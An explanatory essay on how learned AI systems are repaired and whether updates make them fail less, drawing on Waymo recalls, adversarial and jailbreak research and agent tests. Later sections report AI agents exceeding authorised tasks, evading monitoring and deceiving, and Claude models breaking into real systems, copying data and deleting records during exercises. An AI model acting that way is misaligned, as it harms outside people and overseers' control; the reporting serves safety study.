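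Another of the spring's problems is harder to classify. On April 16 Anthropic told Claude to be less wordy by adding a line to its system prompt, the written instructions a model receives before each conversation. Together with other prompt changes, the line made Claude worse at programming, and Anthropic removed it four days later. The line contained no mistake a proofreader could have found, and it did harm only in combination with what the models had learned. According to InfoQ (2026), a technology news site, quality dropped by about 3%, and Anthropic's tests were too narrow to catch it. The company now plans to run broader tests on each model for every change to the system prompt.

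### Changing anything changes everything

Drawing on their experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that programmers can usually improve one part of a well-organised program without disturbing the rest, but that a learned system mixes all its inputs together, so changing one can affect how it uses the others. They called this the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It also applies to the choice of training data and the settings of the training procedure.

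Suppose a system uses two signals that nearly always agree to predict whether a user will accept an invitation, and training gives each a weight of 0.5. If engineers remove one signal and retrain, the weight of the other rises to about 1. Any error in the remaining signal then has about twice the effect on the prediction, even though the engineers did not change that signal.

The problem grows when engineers repair one model by adding another. Training a small second model to correct the first one's mistakes can be quicker than retraining the first. But the second model is fitted to those mistakes, so if someone later improves the first, the corrections may make its output worse. Sculley and colleagues warn that a chain of such corrections can reach a deadlock in which improving any single part makes the whole system perform worse.

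Their paper reports engineering experience and does not measure how much one change affects the rest of a system. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows one small change in detail. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which was trained with its own reward signal, a score that determines which answers training makes more likely. No one intended it, but this signal tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 80 times as many per response as the rest.

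OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers given with the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions of the creatures became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. Some of the rewarded answers probably also became training examples, which reinforced the pattern. Later models also began mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

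### The repairs

Developers have several ways to change learned behaviour. The times below are rough and exclude finding the cause and testing the result.

| Repair | What goes in | Typical time | What it can fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining on failure cases | Inputs that failed, with correct answers | Days to months | A class of similar inputs |
| Adversarial training | Inputs that a deliberate search finds | Days to months | Inputs of the kind the search produces |
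| Fine-tuning on preferences | Pairs of answers, with the better one marked | Days to weeks | Broad tendencies, such as tone |
| Editing internal weights | One wrong association and its correction | Seconds to hours | One fact and some rewordings of it |
| Filters and prompt instructions | A rule, a second model or a sentence | Hours to weeks | Whatever the rule recognises |
| Replacement by a new model | New training data and usually a new design | Months | Potentially anything |

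To retrain the calendar assistant on its failures, developers would collect messages that contain "next Friday" and decide on the right response, which might be to ask the user which date they mean. They would then write many variations, because a handful of examples might teach the model only those exact sentences. They would also mix in examples of tasks it already does well, so that it doesn't get worse at them. A successful repair might also fix "next Tuesday", even if none of the examples mentioned Tuesday. But the retraining might go too far, so that the assistant starts asking which Friday the user means by "this Friday".

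In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make the model fail, add them to the training data with the right answers, retrain, and search again. The inputs might be pictures with changes too small for people to see, or jailbreaks, which get a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent. The method protects best against the kinds of input that the search produces, and an attacker may use another kind. An updated model can also become vulnerable to altered inputs that its predecessor resisted, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes, so developers have to test for this again after every update.

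Fine-tuning on preferred behaviour suits cases with no single right answer. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same request, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The usual weakness is that the preferences reward something slightly different from what the developers want, as with the goblins. A more troublesome example is the refusal of harmless requests. If the training data reward refusing to help with violence but contain few innocent requests that sound similar, the model may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Developers can correct this by adding examples of harmless requests that sound dangerous, but overcorrecting makes the model more willing to answer dangerous ones.

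Editing a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, is the closest thing to changing a line of code. Part of a network represents each input as a list of numbers, k, and multiplies it by a table of weights. A developer can calculate a correction to the table that changes the output for one chosen input, k*, by exactly the desired amount, d. In the simplest version of the method, the output for every other input k then changes by

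- d × (k · k*)/(k* · k*)

The fraction measures how much the two inputs overlap. Rewordings of the same question overlap heavily with the original, so the edit affects them too. Unrelated questions may overlap a little. If the overlap is 0.1, one edit moves their outputs by a tenth of the intended change, which may do no harm. After 1,000 edits in unrelated directions, the unintended changes would typically add up to about three times one intended change (0.1 × √1,000). More careful methods reduce the overlap, but large numbers of edits still carry this risk. An edit can also leave a model inconsistent. If a country moves a public holiday from May to June and a developer edits only the date, the calendar assistant may still treat the week of the old holiday in May as having four working days.

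A filter is a separate program that checks each request or answer and blocks those it classifies as bad. It doesn't change the model, so it cannot cause the model to lose an ability, but it can make the whole system less useful. Suppose 1,000 of an assistant's 10 million daily requests are harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of those but also 0.5% of the harmless ones. It then blocks 950 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones each day, so about 98% of the blocked requests are harmless. Attackers can also rephrase a harmful request until the filter no longer blocks it.

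A new model can remove failures that no other repair could fix, but the old model's repairs do not automatically carry over to it. Developers can reuse the data and tests from those repairs. OpenAI stopped offering the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. For its programming tool Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction in the prompt.

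### What an update breaks

In Gu and colleagues' terms, most of these repairs have better coverage than an ordinary patch, since they reach inputs that nobody listed, but they also risk more disruption. Researchers measure disruption by running the same test on a model before and after an update and counting the negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

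Some flips between right and wrong answers have nothing to do with repair. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both labelled 78.3% of the test pictures correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4%. Replacing one with the other would therefore introduce errors on about 5.2% of the pictures and fix errors on about as many others.

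Language models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates to openly available models of modest size. These are their results for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, made by the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Test | Right before | Of those, wrong after | Share lost | Change in overall score (points) |
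| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1,196 | 31 | 2.6% | +3.1 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 3,437 | 180 | 5.2% | +7.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 125 | 15 | 12.0% | +1.2 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 296 | 40 | 13.5% | +2.8 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% | +2.1 |

Every overall score rose, but on the multiple-choice test the new version got 365 questions wrong that the old version had answered correctly, while correcting about 428 of the old version's errors. After an update, a model from the French company Mistral failed on 55% of the MATH problems it had previously solved, even though its overall score rose by 1.8 points.

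Some of these losses were lucky guesses that did not repeat. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, give a way to estimate how many. If a model with accuracy a either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options, it gets about (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, and Qwen2.5 scored 41.5%, so it got about 6.5% of the questions right by luck. Qwen3 got 56% of all questions wrong. If it also missed 56% of the ones Qwen2.5 had guessed right, about 110 of the 365 lost answers were guesses. The remaining 255 are nearly a quarter of the answers Qwen2.5 knew.

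Cacioli ran repeated trials, which reduce the role of luck, and found a similar pattern. Most questions showed no reliable change between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, often because both versions nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Among the questions with room for change, Qwen3 did reliably better on 47% and reliably worse on 39%.

Updates to commercial models vary widely in how many correct answers they turn wrong. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions of four model families grade how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. With the same instructions, replacing OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini turned 28.0% of the grades from right to wrong. The paper describes this figure as a share of the older model's correct grades, but it fits the paper's accuracy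 figures only as a share of all grades. GPT-4o Mini was right about 58% of the time, so GPT-5 Mini got almost half of those correct grades wrong. Replacing Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 Flash turned only 2.3% of grades from right to wrong.

The losses also depended on the instructions. With a more structured set, the same move to GPT-5 Mini raised accuracy slightly. A company that had carefully tested the first set on the old model would still have found its system broken by the upgrade.

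Training an existing model further seems to lose less knowledge than replacing it. Harmon and colleagues examined almost 30 combinations of a model and a training method that developers use in practice. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, less than earlier research had led them to expect, with larger losses in knowledge of culture. They compared individual questions because an average can hide losses, and they point out that remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another.

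Tests of knowledge may miss other damage from fine-tuning. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (*CapTrack*, 2026) fine-tuned seven models on legal or medical material, then tested them on knowledge and a wide range of other behavior, including refusals, formatting and long conversations. After legal training, one 80-billion-parameter model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro but 16.4% lower on tests of how well its abilities carried over to other languages. Training on examples of good answers caused the most damage, while training on preferences caused less and sometimes restored part of the abilities lost in earlier training.

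Both results can be right, because the studies tested different things. Harmon and colleagues mostly ran multiple-choice tests on models that experienced companies had released, whereas Thede and colleagues trained every model with one fixed recipe and looked at more kinds of behaviour. A law firm that fine-tunes a model for its own use is closer to the situation Thede and colleagues studied.

Developers can reduce the disruption, though usually with some drawback. Yan and colleagues trained a new image classifier to imitate the old one, particularly on pictures the old one had classified correctly. Negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35% of pictures, and the overall error rate hardly changed. For language models, Thede and colleagues found that keeping a model close to its original state limited forgetting but also lost some of the benefit of the new training. Sheng and Lu kept the old version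 in service and sent it the 10% of requests that seemed most at risk. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of three trials, because the old version also gave wrong answers to requests that the new one would have got right.

### Do habits learned from ordinary software mislead?

Some writers on AI safety argue that people are wrong to expect bugs in systems like ChatGPT to be fixable in the way bugs in ordinary software are. People now accept that software bugs can have terrible consequences, but they also assume that a competent team can find and fix the mistake, perhaps at great expense. These writers think that applying this assumption to AI leads people to dismiss the dangers.

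They support their case with three contrasts between ordinary software and machine-learned models. Programmers can trace an ordinary failure to a mistake in the code, but bad behaviour in a model comes from the combined effect of a vast amount of data. FineWeb, a popular public dataset, has about 11 trillion words, which would take one person some 85,000 years to read. A company can specify an ordinary program in advance, while developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and users may discover further abilities months after release. Once programmers have fixed an ordinary bug and added a test for it, it should stay fixed. After retraining a model, however, developers know only that the bad behaviour has stopped for the prompts they tried, and someone may find another prompt that brings it back.

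The last contrast is the most important, because repair makes a system safer only if the fixes last. The contrast is somewhat overstated, since some fixes to ordinary software fail too. Still, a programmer who replaces an unsafe component can often show that no input will reach it again. Usually, nobody can show anything comparable for a retrained language model. The National Academies note that mathematicians and engineers have proved some properties of particular neural networks, but that the methods are hard to apply to large ones.

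The claim about tracing causes is too strong. OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to one reward signal by comparing answers that mentioned them with answers to the same tasks that did not. But it first investigated the habit in November 2025 and found the cause only after releasing GPT-5.4 the following year, even though "goblin" was an unusually easy word to search for.

Engineers who work on large software systems reply that nobody fully understands those systems either. Specialists can take weeks to isolate a small bug, and they never explain some rare ones. Engineers therefore measure how often a system fails instead of predicting the failure rate from its design, and they can measure an AI system the same way. Anthropic's compiler bug supports their argument, since it was an ordinary fault that behaved as erratically as anything a model has learned. The National Academies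 also conclude that existing practices for assuring software apply to software that includes AI.

This reply works well for frequent failures in familiar use but less well for rare disasters. Testing cannot rule those out, so engineers have to rely on understanding the design. Engineers can also split a large program into parts and check each separately, which is much harder with a trained network. Copies of one model also tend to fail on the same inputs, so using them as backups for each other adds little protection.

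A more hopeful reply is that one change in training can remove a whole class of failures, including cases that nobody has reported. Removing the Nerdy reward, for example, removes a cause of the trolls and pigeons as well as the goblins. Ordinary software has few repairs like this, and the closest is probably the switch to memory-safe languages. But a bad change in training can also have broad effects, so these repairs need wider testing than an ordinary patch.

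A hosted model, which runs on its maker's computers, also avoids the problem of users who never install a fix, because they don't have to install anything. A repair may still not reach everyone at once. Anthropic released its correction for the misdirected requests on September 4, 2025, and took until September 16 to extend it to all its own services and Google's cloud. It was still extending the correction to customers who used Claude through Amazon when it published its account. Models that people have downloaded to their own machines get no automatic repairs.

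Central updating delivers mistakes as efficiently as repairs. Claude Code's instruction to be less wordy took effect without users having to accept it, and they could not keep the previous version while others tried the new one. Makers can limit the harm by releasing each change to a small group first. Anthropic did this in 2025 and planned to do it more gradually after the problems of 2026.

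## Do machine-learned systems fail less as their failures are found and corrected?

An update to a learned system can fix failures that nobody has reported, but it can also break things that used to work. The only way to find out which effect is larger is to count failures over several rounds of correction, and few organisations publish such counts. The best data are on driverless cars, because American operators must report their crashes to the government. For image classifiers and language models, most of the evidence comes from tests, which may differ greatly from ordinary use.

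### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to Waymo, they were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, whoever was at fault. The company estimates that human drivers would have been in 3.77 per million on the same mix of streets, which makes its rate 82% lower. It estimates that its rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 95% lower than that of human drivers.

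The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, studied 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds. The figure for all crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. The all-crash figure is less certain than the injury figure because human drivers don't report about half of their crashes to the police.

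Both analyses suggest that Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers, but that doesn't establish whether the cars are improving. The first row below comes from a study by Waymo's researchers that *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites, the second from the newsletter Understanding AI, and the rest from Waymo's own updates, including one from June (Waymo, 2026).

| Total miles without a driver | Data up to | Injury crashes, compared with human drivers |
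| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.1 million | October 2023 | 80% fewer |
| 96 million | June 2025 | 80% fewer |
| 170.7 million | December 2025 | 82% fewer |
| 220 million | March 2026 | 82% fewer |
| 271.3 million | June 2026 | 82% fewer |

Total mileage grew 38-fold, but the comparison hardly changed. If the injury-crash rate had fallen as 1/t, as the failure rate of mature software does, it would have ended at about a thirty-eighth of its starting value.

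These are running totals, so they could hide a recent improvement. Subtracting one total from the next gives a rough check. The December figures from Waymo, 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, imply about 121 crashes, and the June figures imply about 182. The miles added in between therefore brought roughly 60 more, or 0.60 per million, which is 15% lower than before. But the estimate for human drivers on the added miles is also lower, by about 9%, so Waymo seems to have been driving on safer streets. What remains is an improvement of about 7%, and with so few crashes even the full 15% could easily be chance. (The added miles also include some older ones in Atlanta, which the December total left out.)

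*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) suggests using a reliability growth model called Crow-AMSAA to estimate how many miles a driverless car needs to prove itself. In the model's usual form, the expected number of failures in the first t miles is

- λ × t^β

where λ sets the scale. If β is 1 the system is not improving, and the further β is below 1, the faster the failure rate falls. Waymo's two totals give a β of about 0.88. At that pace, driving ten times as many miles would lower the crash rate by about a quarter.

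Waymo's crash rate might stay flat even while its engineers correct many faults. The main reason is probably that the company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear collisions, which now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Presumably many of these are other people driving into the back of a Waymo, and retraining the software can't change how those people drive. When Understanding AI reviewed 45 of the most serious crashes from a period in 2025, the one that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

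Waymo also keeps expanding into new places, where its cars have less experience of the conditions. It corrected many of its failures before the record began, during years of testing with a person behind the wheel, so the table may cover only the period after the failure rate had largely levelled off.

Waymo's pooled figures cover many versions of its software. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says the technology changes so often that results from older miles may not apply to the current cars. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to compare, and that most of the miles are recent. Waymo is right on both points, but the published totals aren't enough to tell whether any particular update made the cars safer.

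### More crashes at a lower rate

Across all American operators, the crash rate seems to have fallen more clearly. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, divided the crash reports that operators filed with the government by an estimate of the miles they drove:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash reports | 537 | 1,021 |
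| Estimated miles | 57 million | 187 million |
| Reports per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 |

Waymo's crash rate fell by about 42% while the number of crashes nearly doubled. Most of these crashes damaged property and injured nobody, so the decline could be real even if the injury rate barely changed.

The mileage figures are the weak part of this calculation. A trade association estimates the industry's total annually, but not by calendar year, and the estimates that Mengesha and colleagues used stopped at May 2025. They therefore interpolated the 2024 figure and derived the 2025 figure from Waymo's announced mileage milestones and estimates of its share of the total. They allow for an error of a factor of 1.5 either way. If the true figure for 2025 were 125 million miles, the rate would be 8.2 per million and most of the improvement would disappear. The government also relaxed its reporting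 rules for minor crashes in June 2025, which would lower the count even if the cars were no safer.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the incident rate fell between 2020 and 2024, but not by enough to rule out chance (p = 0.27). This is a weaker test because it divided incidents from several states by miles driven in California alone.

### RAND's estimate, ten years later

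In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least that safe, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

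Waymo has now driven almost exactly that distance. In March, Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, a rate at which it could cover another 275 million in about 16 months. Kalra and Paddock were right that a small test fleet could not settle the question, but Waymo accumulated its miles by carrying passengers, which it did on weaker evidence.

But the distance doesn't prove what the 2016 calculation was meant to prove, because that calculation assumes no deaths and a car that stays the same throughout. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes because it doesn't have enough miles yet. Its evidence is much better for injuries, which happen often enough to compare.

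### A failure that came back three times

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. The injury comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeway driving on these trips.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes how Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times in April 2026, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how its cars learned of and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had either not recognised the construction zone or had prioritised avoiding another hazard.

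Waymo stopped its freeway service and retrained or rewrote the parts responsible. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car down if it might be in one. Every car capable of driverless operation had the new software by June 29. The rollout took no more than two weeks, and few owners of ordinary software patch every machine that quickly.

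The failures returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight cases of cars entering closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated its software again on November 6 to keep its cars out of closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into a closed lane. Another car had meanwhile tried to get around police vehicles holding back traffic. On November 11 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere.

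Waymo made three corrections, and after each one its cars entered closed lanes again. There were 13 entries before the first recall and another 11 before the second. The rate may still have fallen, because the fleet had grown and may have been driving many more freeway miles in the autumn, but Waymo does not publish those miles, so nobody outside the company can calculate it. None of the 11 later entries led to a collision.

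In Gu and colleagues' terms, each correction seems to have covered only some of the inputs that triggered the fault. Road crews close lanes in many ways, with signs, cones, trucks or a person waving, and a fix for one arrangement may not work for another. The entries also came in clusters. Every car runs the same software, so when one misreads a row of cones, the cars behind it are likely to misread it too. Human drivers make more mistakes overall, but they seldom all make the same mistake on the same night.

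The recall covers all 4,488 cars, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. This works, but it changes the cars' operational profile without fixing the fault.

Other recalls were also meant to correct failures in unusual situations. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) described cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that slowed for flooded roads but did not stop. The second recall of November 2026 was for cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to, and Rivers reports that Waymo had not yet found a remedy. These situations are so rare that they barely affect an injury rate, so a car can keep getting slightly safer per mile while its makers discover new kinds of mistake.

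### Image classifiers under attack

Waymo learns of most failures because its cars happen to meet a difficult situation. Researchers who attack image classifiers create the difficult situations themselves.

In 2013 researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. Others soon proposed defences, many of which lasted only months. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making it harder for standard attacks to work out which changes to try, and the paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues) described attacks that got past 13 newer defences, even though their developers had tried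 to test them against attacks designed to defeat them.

In most of these cases the developers had measured a real fall in the failure rate, but only under the attacks they tried. An attacker who knows about the defence uses a different attack. A published robustness figure is therefore more like an upper limit, which a more thorough search for attacks can lower.

Adversarial training, which means retraining a system on successful attacks, has lasted better. RobustBench, a public ranking, tests every entry against the same strong set of attacks. Its best-known test uses tiny pictures from ten categories, and the attacker may change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range. A well-known classifier from 2018 gets about 44% of the altered pictures right. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported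 a record of about 74%. The failure rate had roughly halved in six years, though good classifiers label the unaltered pictures almost perfectly.

Much of that gain came from larger models and more training data. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy will level off at about 90% however much computing power developers use. They estimate that people would do no better, because some of the altered pictures no longer clearly match their labels, so the test itself causes some of the remaining failures. The test also covers only one kind of alteration, so a classifier that withstands tiny changes in colour may still fail when an object has a sticker on it or is photographed from an odd angle.

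### Jailbreaks and the filters that block them

In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues (2024) assume that some jailbreaks will always get through, and test how well a developer can respond after seeing one. In their best method, a language model writes many variations on the observed jailbreak, and the developers train a filter to recognise them. Trained from one example of each type, the filter cut the success rate of further jailbreaks of the same type by a factor of more than 240, and of different types by a factor of more than 15.

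The difference between a 240-fold and a 15-fold reduction matters a great deal to a determined attacker. Suppose a type of jailbreak worked 48% of the time before the repair. Dividing by 240 leaves a 0.2% chance of success per attempt, and dividing by 15 leaves 3.2%. If attempts are independent, someone facing the 0.2% filter needs about 350 tries for an even chance of success, while someone who changes the approach needs about 21. Developers can reduce the risk by closing the accounts of people who keep trying, but only if they notice the attempts.

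Later tests of such filters have had very different results. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers reported that filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The company then invited the public to try. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four of them got through all eight levels, and one of those four found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for nearly any request. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

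These results are less contradictory than they look, because Nasr and colleagues tested mainly research prototypes that nobody was maintaining, while Anthropic had spent a lot of money on a narrow range of dangerous topics and kept repairing what testers found. In both cases, as with image classifiers, a low success rate on a fixed set of attempts is weak evidence of how often new ones will succeed.

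The effort needed to find a jailbreak may be a better measure. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. They had still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. In early 2026, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* described a set of filters that needed less computation, held up well through 1,700 hours of attacks, and refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests. So repair seems to be making jailbreaks harder to find when a developer keeps working on it, and fewer ordinary requests are being refused. But seven hours is not long for a skilled attacker, and one person who finds a working method can share it with everyone else.

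### Getting the same question right every time

Most people who use a language model are not attacking it. They want it to be right, and to be right again tomorrow.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average was 86% when a question counted only if the model got it right consistently over repeated tries and slightly different versions. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get five answers in a row right about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). The exam probably understates how well models do on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that some model had already got wrong.

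In other tests, leading models lose much less when they have to be consistent. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked models about changes in land use over four decades of satellite pictures, and ran 226 of the questions three times each. Its counts give these results for five of the models:

| Model | Right on an average run | Right on all three runs | Questions never right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 85.4% | 20 |
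| GPT-6 Sol | 88.6% | 84.1% | 16 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 83.9% | 81.4% | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.1% | 41.2% | 50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.4% | 18.6% | 84 |

Of Opus 5.5's wrong answers, 79% were to questions that it missed on all three runs. If it had made its mistakes at random, it would have got only about 70% of the questions right on all three runs. This consistency helps with repair, because developers can reproduce a mistake that happens every time and see whether a change has removed it. The weaker models at the bottom of the table have many more questions that they only sometimes get right, and developers can learn little about those from a single test run.

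GPT-6.1 Sol, the later version, was more consistent than GPT-6 Sol, with mixed results on 11 questions compared with 20. But it got nearly twice as many questions wrong on every run, so part of that consistency came from repeated failures.

### Longer tasks

AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps on their own, have more chances to fail the longer they work. The evaluation group METR measures them on tasks, mostly in software, that it has sorted by how long a human expert takes. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's early results roughly fitted a simple rule, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task. If h is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, then

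- chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with an h of one hour succeeds on a quarter of two-hour tasks. It succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of 19 minutes or less, and at least 99% of the time only on tasks of less than a minute.

METR found in March 2025 that h, the length of task that leading AI agents complete half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Under Ord's rule, the failure rate per minute is proportional to 1/h, so it had halved about every seven months. Reliability improved far more slowly in mature software, and nothing in Waymo's record shows improvement this fast.

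Later results from METR fit the rule less well:

| Model | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Ord's prediction for 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |

The failure rate per minute fell almost fivefold between the two models according to the 50% column, and by a factor of 1.8 according to the 80% column. The newer model could sometimes finish very long tasks but still failed a fair number of short ones, which suggests that some tasks, even among the short ones, required something it could not do. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was very uncertain, ranging from under two hours to more than twenty. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the figures are a better guide to the shape of the curve than to current ability.

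The 80% column matters more to a user who needs an agent to be right nearly every time, and a 99% column would matter even more if it could be measured. It is also doubtful how much of this progress counts as repair. Each new model had more training of every kind, and METR's tests can't separate the effect of correcting known failures from that of building a more capable system.

### When the next version is worse

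Agents can also fail by doing things they aren't permitted to do. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune.

That pattern might mean that the agents have behaved better since the summer, or only that OpenAI takes months to investigate and publish a case. OpenAI does not say how many tasks its agents carried out, so the count cannot be converted into a failure rate. The count also depends on how closely OpenAI monitors its agents. METR tested that monitoring in the summer and found several ways an agent could avoid it. If OpenAI closes those gaps, it may well record more cases even while its agents are improving, as Firefox's count of security fixes rose when Mozilla searched harder.

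Tests before release allow a fairer comparison, because developers can test the old and new versions in the same situations. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its makers and users intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and difficulty keeping to its authorised tasks.

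OpenAI had good reason to improve the new version's behaviour and months of published failures to learn from, but the model got worse in these respects. Developers therefore can't assume that each round of training will add to the repairs made in the previous one. The tests happened to cover the behaviour that had deteriorated, so users were spared it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

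## Does the pattern hold as systems become more flexible?

A calendar app does a few things, so years of use will cover most of them. An AI agent can write software, search a company's files or place orders, and each new ability adds uses where nobody has counted its failures yet. Researchers disagree about how far experience with the old uses applies to the new ones.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe, unknown tendency to misbehave across many situations, based partly on experience with earlier models. But it acknowledges that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some harmful behaviour may appear only in particular contexts and be hard to find.

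### Treating the internet as a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, a model was asked to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

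Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system and stopped when it realised the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abandon its task.

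Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational mistakes, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. After closer study, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 exercise with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

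Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs when Anthropic recreated the situation in a real simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute saw something similar in a separate exercise where it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

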